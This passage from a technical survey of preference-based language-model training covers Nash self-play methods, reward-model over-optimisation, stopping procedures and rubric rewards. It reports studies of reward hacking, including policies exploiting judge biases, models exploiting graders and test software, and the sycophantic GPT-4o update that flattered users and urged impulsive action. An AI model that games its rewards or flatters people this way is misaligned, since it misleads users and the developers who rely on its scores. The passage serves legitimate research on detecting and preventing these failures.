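**A KL penalty** pulls the policy back towards a fixed point on every update. This pull must outweigh the outward drift, so a weak penalty requires small steps. In this game, the policy spirals inwards if η is below about 2.1 at τ = 0.1, or below 0.24 at τ = 0.01. Liu and colleagues proved a more general result for exact updates. With the largest step their proof allows, reducing the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium tenfold takes at most about 230 updates at τ = 0.1 and 23,000 at τ = 0.01.

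The penalised equilibrium can also lose to an opponent that ignores the penalty. Suppose the reference model writes rock 61% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 6%. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium is 26% rock, 49% paper and 25% scissors, and an opponent that always writes scissors wins 61.6% of the time.

**A mixture opponent** changes more slowly than the policy because part of it is the fixed reference model, so the best reply to it also changes more slowly.

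**The extragradient method** makes a trial update, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the original policy and updates it with those win rates. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies this method to Nash learning. The related optimistic update needs only one training step per round because it extrapolates from the current and previous win rates. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that, after an initial phase, the last policy of an optimistic method converges without a KL penalty. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which can write countless responses that nobody would prefer to a sensible one.

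**Proximal-point methods** add a second penalty for moving away from the previous policy, solve the resulting game, and then repeat from the solution. COMAL uses INPO to solve a KL-penalised game, makes the result the new reference model and repeats. Liu and colleagues proved that its last policy converges to the unpenalised equilibrium, under a similar assumption about which responses have positive probability. But this equilibrium reflects any errors in the learned preference model, and changing the reference removes the restraint the original model provided.

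### What Nash Prox adds

Most of these proofs, like the one for Nash-MD, let training set each response's probability separately. In the paper that introduced Nash Prox, Tiapkin and colleagues analysed policies whose probabilities all depend on shared weights, as in a neural network. They proved that the last policy from self-play policy gradients (equivalent to online IPO) converges with high probability if

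τ · m ≥ G²

Here G limits how far the policy's probabilities can move for a given change in the weights, and m measures how steep the objective remains when the policy is far from its best reply. Below this limit, the best reply may move faster than the policy can approach it.

In the simplest case, a policy with one adjustable logit per response, the constants in the proof rule out any τ of 1 or less. This excludes every practical setting, including the values from 0.001 to 0.1 used in the experiments. Tiapkin and colleagues don't know whether weak penalties cause instability or the proof's limit is stricter than necessary. In their rock–paper–scissors test at τ = 0.01, all the methods they tried, including Nash Prox, sometimes moved away from the equilibrium before approaching it again.

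A proximal-point version provably converges without this lower limit on τ. For policies that respond to different prompts, however, the guarantee requires roughly 100 times as many updates and 10,000 times as many comparisons to reduce the remaining gap tenfold. It also assumes that the network is flexible and well behaved in ways that are hard to check for a language model.

Nash Prox is the practical approximation. It keeps a target policy, a running average of recent weights, and changes the online IPO update to

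(p − 1/2 − τ · h − τ_target · h_target) · [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)]

where h_target is the change in the log-odds of y against y′ since the target policy. Tiapkin and colleagues set τ_target to ten times τ. The method needs one more set of weights in memory but no extra sampling.

The experiments trained small adapters on Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, for one pass over 80,200 prompts, or about 2,505 updates. A 2-billion-parameter preference model supplied the training signal, and a separate 27-billion-parameter model judged the results on held-out prompts.

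| Win rate of | Against the supervised model | Against online DPO | Against online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

The 99.9% confidence intervals for the comparisons between trained policies are ±1.7 percentage points. But the judge saw each pair in both orders, and Tiapkin and colleagues discarded the roughly 40% of comparisons in which its choice depended on the order. Counting those as ties would reduce Nash Prox's win rate from 56.3% to about 53.8% against online IPO, and from 53.4% to about 52.1% against online DPO. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The experiment suggests that Nash Prox is slightly better after one pass, but it doesn't test whether the method allows longer training.

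Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and the extragradient method out of this comparison because the available code was too slow. They estimated that each configuration would take around 1,000 GPU-hours. The bottleneck for Nash-MD was sampling from the mixture. The extragradient code was slow because it repeatedly moved the optimiser's state in and out of GPU memory, and better software could considerably reduce the time this takes.

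### Stalls without cycling

Progress can also stop because the useful signal becomes small relative to the noise. At an unpenalised equilibrium, every response the policy writes wins half the time, so the average update is zero. Each comparison still ends in a win or a loss, so individual comparisons remain just as noisy. It takes about 100 comparisons to put a 60% win rate two standard errors above 50%, but about 2,500 for a 52% win rate. Tiapkin and colleagues' proof for noisy updates therefore requires batches that grow in proportion to the number of updates.

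Self-play also learns only from responses that the policy samples. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that ordinary sampling can miss rare, high-quality responses, so a run may stop improving even though the preference model would rank a better response higher.

### A win rate stuck at one half

In self-play, the policy's win rate against itself is 50% by definition, whether the policy is improving, stalling or getting worse. Reward-based training, by contrast, produces a score that rises, although that score may be misleading.

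Comparing each policy with the previous one is not much better. The exact update always shifts probability towards responses that beat the current policy, so in the rock–paper–scissors table every policy beats its predecessor. Yet after 23 consecutive wins, the latest policy wins only 45.7% of comparisons with the starting policy.

A developer therefore needs several fixed opponents, because the starting model alone soon becomes too easy to beat. Liu and colleagues compared every checkpoint with a pool of seven policies: the supervised model and the best checkpoint from each of six training runs. Even a pool can miss a weakness that none of its members exploits. Finding the strongest opponent would require training a new policy against the frozen checkpoint.

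### Exploiting a pairwise preference model

A pairwise preference model avoids the errors that come from forcing preferences into a single score. But it is still trained on a finite set of comparisons, so a policy can learn to produce responses that the model wrongly ranks above better ones. Optimising preferences directly can therefore still lead to reward hacking, although Munos and colleagues saw the potential to avoid it as an advantage of the approach.

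Wu and colleagues observed this when they trained Mistral-7B for three rounds on preferences from PairRM, a pairwise model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo and corrected for its bias towards long answers. The starting model scored 17.1%, and its answers averaged 1,676 characters.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length after round 3 |
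|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |
| Iterative DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |

PairRM ranked each round of iterative IPO above the one before, and ranked the third round above SPPO's. GPT-4 Turbo gave the opposite ranking in both comparisons. Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to PairRM's bias towards long answers, which fits the jump in length. Skills outside the preference data also declined. Iterative DPO's score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 41.9% before training to 32.3% after the third round.

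Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO had not over-optimised PairRM, because choosing the best of 16 answers with PairRM still raised the final policy's win rate by 3.6 points. This test is too weak, since PairRM can still pick out the better answers a policy writes even after the policy has learned some of PairRM's errors. Another group's iterative DPO model also gained about 3.6 points, even though its answers averaged 2,736 characters.

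In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) ran SPPO on Mistral-7B for nine rounds. The win rate peaked at 29.2% in round 3 and then declined, which they attribute to PairRM making errors on unfamiliar responses. Adding a KL penalty to SPPO raised the win rate to 34.2% after three rounds, and combining KL penalties in both directions raised it to 35.4%. The usual penalty also made responses more varied, whereas plain SPPO made them slightly less varied.

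*S-SPPO* (2026) finds that self-play policies also degenerate when the pairwise preference model gives one response a decisive win over another that means practically the same thing. To prevent this, it adjusts the training signal for such pairs and keeps the policy's internal representations of different responses apart.

Pairwise models can still be a good choice. In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used INPO to train a Llama-3-8B model for three rounds. It scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with a pairwise model and 37.6% when trained with a reward model. The pairwise model may simply have been more accurate, and three rounds are too few to show which kind takes longer to exploit.

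Developers can often tell cycling from exploitation by comparing old and new checkpoints using both the preference model from training and an independent judge. If the policy is cycling, the preference model will prefer some earlier checkpoint to the latest one. If the policy is exploiting the preference model's errors, that model will keep preferring the latest checkpoint while the independent judge does not. Iterative IPO in Wu and colleagues' experiment fits the pattern of exploitation.

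### How long published runs lasted

The number of rounds is a poor measure of training length because rounds differ in size, so the table also gives the number of passes over the prompts.

| Run | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO, Wu and colleagues | 3 rounds, 1 pass | Chat win rate still rising; average on six other benchmarks peaked in round 2 |
| SPPO, Tang and colleagues | 9 rounds | Best in round 3 |
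| INPO, Zhang and colleagues | 3 rounds | Improved on the starting model; too short to show a decline |
| INPO, Liu and colleagues | 42 rounds, 7 passes | Declined after pass 5 |
| COMAL, Liu and colleagues | 42 rounds, 7 passes | Improved until pass 6 |
| Nash Prox, Tiapkin and colleagues | 1 pass | Slightly ahead of online DPO and online IPO |

Liu and colleagues' runs are the longest by far. They trained the small model Qwen2-1.5B on preferences from an 8-billion-parameter pairwise model, and each round took about five hours on eight GPUs. They ran INPO with either a weak or a strong restraint on how far each round could move the policy. The win rate against the supervised model fell from 77.0% at the best checkpoint to 70.4% at the last with the strong restraint, and from 73.7% to 68.6% with the weak one.

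The same preference model judged these runs and supplied their training signal, so exploiting its errors can't explain the decline. Liu and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is plausible because the test prompts were new and each training prompt had been used many times. The results also don't match the theory of cycling. INPO should converge, but it declined. Iterative IPO should cycle, but its best and last checkpoints had identical win rates against the supervised, DPO and IPO models, so it probably hadn't declined by the end. However, its answers quickly grew longer, and it improved less than the other methods.

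COMAL's best checkpoint beat the best INPO checkpoint in only 51.3% of comparisons, which is within sampling error of a tie. Its advantage was larger at the end of training, when it beat the more restrained INPO run 58.4% of the time. This suggests that updating the reference model did more to delay the decline than to raise the peak.

These experiments give developers little evidence for planning more than a few rounds of Nash training. None used human judges, and the only runs longer than nine rounds used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, judged by the same preference model used to train it. None shows a language model going round a preference cycle rather than getting worse for some other reason. They include no long run of Nash Prox, and the extragradient method was too slow for Tiapkin and colleagues' language-model test. A published number of rounds may not carry over to other preference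 models or prompts.

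## Deciding when to stop and how to train longer

A developer who measures quality independently during a run can stop when quality is near its peak, whatever causes the later decline. But raising that peak takes a better training signal, and researchers have tested most ways to provide one only on small models or in short runs.

### A stopping procedure

1. **Fix an outside measure before training.** Choose the prompts, the judge and the size of difference that will count as real, and reserve a second set of prompts for the final comparison. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favours the latest checkpoint.
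2. **Save checkpoints densely.** Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, evaluated a 600-step run every 20 steps and found its peak near step 240. DPO runs with a small β can peak even sooner. A checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes, so keeping 30 of them needs about 480.
3. **Plot quality against KL divergence from the original model as well as against steps.** If quality is flat while the KL divergence rises, the policy is changing without improving. If both are flat, the policy has nearly stopped changing, and more steps with the same settings are unlikely to help.
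4. **Stop at the peak of the outside measure.** A peak is visible only afterwards, so training has to continue until the scores have clearly fallen. The developer then goes back to the best checkpoints and compares them on the reserved prompts, in case the highest score was partly luck.

The following log is invented. An independent judge compared each checkpoint's answers to 500 prompts with the starting model's.

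| Step | Proxy reward | KL divergence in nats | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 4 | 61% | 210 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 9 | 67% | 235 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 16 | 69% | 270 |
| 400 | 2.3 | 27 | 66% | 340 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 41 | 60% | 430 |

With 500 prompts, each win rate is uncertain by about 4 points either way. The drop at step 400 could therefore be noise, and the developer continues. By step 500 the win rate is 9 points below its highest value, about three standard errors, so the developer stops the run.

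Steps 200 and 300 are the main candidates. The developer compares them on 1,000 reserved prompts, and step 300 wins 51%, which is within sampling error of a tie. Step 200 is the better choice because it achieves about the same quality at a distance of 9 nats instead of 16. If step 300 had won 56%, it would have been worth the extra distance. The growing length of the answers is another reason to prefer step 200, since many judges favour long answers and the true decline may have started before the measured one. If the developer had used the proxy reward alone, they would have selected step 500, which is no better than step 100.

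A single win rate can also hide a trade-off between skills. Lambert notes that the Olmo 3 developers chose to release a checkpoint with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores over others that did better on chat benchmarks judged by a language model. It is also best to decide before the run which skills take priority.

### Outside measures that mislead

A judge trained on the same preferences as the reward model is a poor independent check. Lambert describes a test at Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. They optimised the policy against one model and scored it with both. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, object that both models started from the same pretraining data, so they probably shared errors that led the test to understate reward hacking. In their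 own experiments, scores from a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models fell less than scores from PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data.

Yang and colleagues argue that a biased judge can still show where quality peaks, because a constant bias moves the whole quality curve up or down but can't make it fall while the proxy reward rises. This is right, but a bias towards a particular feature isn't constant if the policy produces more of that feature as training goes on. If the judge and the reward model both favour lists, for example, the measured peak will come too late or not at all.

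Users' immediate reactions can mislead in the same way. Lambert recounts that Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 with an experimental version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The model Meta actually released ranked far lower.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few weeks later, the sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier passed OpenAI's checks, partly because users liked it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. Besides including the reward based on users' ratings, the update changed how memory and recent data were used.

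Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Lambert says the ratings overpowered the main rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning always optimises whichever objective is easiest to improve. OpenAI is more tentative in its own explanation, which blames several changes and reports no experiment that separates their effects.

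Before the release, the offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, as did the A/B tests. But the A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they partly measured the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to earn good ratings was therefore likely to do well on them.

Some expert testers were uneasy about the update, but they focused more on changes in tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. It had to weigh good metrics against the testers' unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

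The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it also committed to measuring sycophancy before releases, adding an optional test phase for users, and blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Developers can do the same for checkpoints by measuring specific behaviours, such as agreement with false claims, and deciding in advance which objections from testers will stop a run.

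### Retraining the reward model between rounds

The most direct way to move the peak is to collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses, retrain the reward model and continue. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds on AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for simulating preference training. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preference labels. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. Each round collected new preferences for 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty.

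In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero at KL divergences above about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences, and the proxy and gold scores were much closer. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

Training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds worked best, as it provided both fresher data and more of it. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first one, so fresh responses help even when the amount of data stays the same. Averaging the scores or weights of the successive reward models was no better than using the latest one, at least at the smaller size.

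The starting point of each round mattered as well.

| Policy at the start of each round | Result |
|---|---|
| The original supervised model | Most reliable, but each round discards the previous policy's progress |
| The latest policy | Over-optimised again in round 2 and never recovered |
| A mixture of the last round's first and final weights | Improved steadily, but did not rescue badly over-optimised runs |

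When training continued from the latest policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the loss of entropy during prolonged training. However, each round was long enough to cause severe over-optimisation. A developer who stopped each round near its peak gold score would continue from a less over-optimised policy and might not need to restart.

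The experiment was unusually thorough in using eight random seeds for nearly every setting, but the models were tiny and the labels were simulated. Retraining can also help less than expected when the new data depend on the old reward model, as in Baldo and colleagues' counselling run. Even good new data raise the useful KL budget only slowly.

### Ensembles of reward models

If reward models make different errors, a response that gets too high a score from one may not get too high a score from the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preferences with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The next table shows the result of each method on invented scores, with 0.5 as the multiple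 of the variance.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Fools every model | 3.9, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The mean still ranks the second response above the sound one, while the two cautious rules don't. None of the rules helps with the third response.

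Bradley–Terry also leaves a constant free for each prompt, so the lowest score may come from the model with the lowest constant rather than the one that rates the response lowest relative to other responses. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-n selection, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimisation with n as high as 12,500, but averaging the ensemble's scores did lead to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

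PPO was harder to control because, without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it over 3,000 steps with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Four or five reward models were enough, since going from four to five made little difference.

These experiments can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with its proxies. If the gold model overrates lists, any increase in lists counts as a real improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and also inspected the policies' responses. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch, with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each five times. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining and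 differed only in fine-tuning.

The largest of these reward models all had about 71% accuracy on the summarisation test set, but two with different pretraining chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. This disagreement makes an ensemble useful. In best-of-n selection, summaries chosen by ensembles with different pretraining won 90% of comparisons with the supervised model's output, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models.

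Policy-gradient training still exploited errors that all members of the ensemble shared. About 8% of responses in the helpfulness data were lists, compared with roughly 50% of responses from the policy trained on an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer claims to get wrong.

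*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a result that fits both sets of experiments. If the errors of the ensemble's members are unbiased, the shortfall from training on the true reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of members. Quadrupling the ensemble would halve the guaranteed limit on the shortfall. If all the members have the same bias, adding more doesn't remove it.

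With 8-billion-parameter models, using five reward models instead of one would raise the memory for RLOO from about 160 gigabytes to 224. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating the uncertainty of a single trained reward model to avoid this extra memory use. For most developers, an ensemble of reward models is worth trying when labels are noisy, but they should still check the language model for habits that every reward model in the ensemble favors.

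### Reward models that adapt to the policy

Fully retraining a large reward model after every policy update would take too much compute, so Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, updates only a small part of it. An added attention component feeds the policy's final-layer activations into the reward model, and training adjusts only this component and the layer that outputs the score. R2M gives the activations more weight as the run proceeds.

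After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and trains the reward model to score the first above the second. A second term in the loss spreads out the scores for each prompt, because responses late in training tend to receive nearly equal rewards. Adding R2M to ordinary RLOO raised the win rate by 5.2–8.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.3% on summaries, with little extra computation.

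R2M needs no new labels, which is also its main weakness. The reward model decides which response in each new pair is better, so if it overrates apologies, the pairs will train it to keep doing so. Spreading out the scores can also exaggerate meaningless differences. The higher win rates are evidence that the policy's activations are useful to a reward model, but they don't show that R2M corrects mistakes about what people want, or how much longer a run can continue. The penalties that Baldo and colleagues wrote during training use a second model's judgement, so they can catch some errors that R2M would reinforce.

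### Why long runs use verifiable rewards

Developers can avoid many of these problems when a program can check the answer. Unlike a learned reward model, a program that compares a final number with the correct one doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes. Olmo 3's mathematics scores were still rising after 2,300 steps of training that relied mostly on such checks, whereas Baldo and colleagues' learned reward led to a decline within 200 steps. The two runs differ in many other ways, but the contrast helps explain why developers have moved their longest runs to verifiable rewards.

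These rewards are reliable only for what they check. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that a program checking only the final answer rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation. Lambert describes models that exploit the grader, the test software or their own tools instead of solving the task. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable checkers, cites several studies of this kind of reward hacking.

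Verifiable rewards also don't cover most of what preference training is for. No program can check whether a reply to a grieving person is tactful. Olmo 3's chat score fell while the skills a program could check improved.

### Rubrics for open-ended tasks

A rubric offers a middle way. It is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, such as "mentions when to see a doctor", and a language model judges whether the response meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

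R(y) = Σ w_k · s_k(y) / Σ w_k

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is 1 if the judge decides the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Rubrics are easier to inspect than a learned score, but adding up the criteria lets strengths make up for serious failures, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that meets nine but gives a dangerous dose scores 0.9, while a safe answer that misses two minor points scores 0.8. One alternative is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the response meets them all.

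In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested how much the judge matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weaker, cheaper judge or a stronger, more expensive one. A panel of three frontier models checked the results. The table covers the medical runs.

| | Weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini | Stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B |
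|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the starting model's responses | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of the gain by step 450 | Still improving at the last checkpoint |

The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size: accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, crediting something the answer only implied, and accepting a related but different point. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often.

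Using a better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubric. When a panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the starting model, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% covered correctness or things to avoid.

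HealthBench would therefore have been a misleading outside measure for this run. It also scores answers with rubrics, and about three quarters of the rubric weight rewards answers for including something. The run's HealthBench scores were still rising at the end. At least one judge should compare whole answers without seeing the criteria used in training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample ten responses to each prompt and compute how likely the same policy would be to write them without the rubric. The average difference in log-probability per token approaches zero as the policy learns to write as if it had seen the rubric. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. But with the stronger judge, the signal kept improving until the last checkpoint,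 even though the panel, judging without a rubric, preferred the starting model. The signal can help detect when the policy has stopped making real progress and is exploiting the judge instead, but it can't detect when the rubric is incomplete.

Yang and colleagues found a similar decline in Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much, graded the checkpoints. On medical questions, the largest model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2%, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Late in that run, every response reached the length limit, and many were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

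Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then adds no reward on steps that omit that criterion. The table compares 50% dropout with the full rubric for the 8-billion-parameter model, using the outside judge's scores.

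| | Full rubric | Rubric dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: peak | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medical: average over steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science: peak | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science: average over steps 400–600 | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slows the decline. A developer who already stops at the peak would gain 0.3 points on medical questions and 2.3 on science questions, and with one run per setting these differences may be noise. But dropout adds almost no overhead and gives some protection to a developer who evaluates too rarely and trains past the peak. The outside judge also graded against rubrics, so it could have missed the kind of harm that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

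Other researchers try to repair the rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows why this is necessary. On a question where the evidence did not support a definite answer, a response that confidently gave a probability of 0.0% earned 64 more points than an honest one. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for such defects before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. It also tests whether a judge still gives credit after the relevant passage is removed from the answer. This matters because taking away undeserved credit for one criterion can turn a positive GRPO advantage into a negative one.

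To test methods for detecting this kind of hacking, researchers need runs in which they know what the policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) create such runs by giving the judge a known bias. They then test whether an AI agent can tell from the training logs when the hacking started.

### Remedies compared

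The table includes two remedies from earlier sections, filtering similar pairs and adding penalties during a run.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the peak of an outside measure | Any decline the measure can detect | Regular judging, and some training past the peak | Strong: many experiments show a rise and fall, but stopping does not raise the peak |
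| Retraining the reward model on new preferences | Errors on responses unlike the old data | New labels and a new reward model each round | Good in simulation: Wolf and colleagues saw gains flatten after three rounds |
| Ensemble of reward models | Errors that differ between reward models | Four or five reward models in memory | Good for unshared errors: Coste and colleagues found large gains, Eisenstein and colleagues smaller ones and persistent shared errors |
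| Reward model that adapts to the policy | A reward model that lags behind the policy | Small | Limited: Huang and colleagues report better win rates, but the method adds no new labels |
| Penalties added during the run | Habits repeated across responses | A language model to find flaws and another to check every response | Limited: a smaller decline on two tasks |
| Filtering similar pairs before DPO | Likelihood displacement | Most of the preference data | Limited: tested on refusals |
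| Verifiable rewards | Errors of a learned reward | Restricted to answers that a program can check | Good for long runs in mathematics, but no help with tone or tact |
| Stronger rubric judge | Credit for criteria the response does not meet | A more expensive judge for every response | Good: Mahmoud and colleagues found far fewer errors, but the rubric's gaps remained |
| Rubric dropout | Shortcuts that satisfy the same criteria at every step | Almost none | Moderate: Yang and colleagues found a slower decline but a similar peak |
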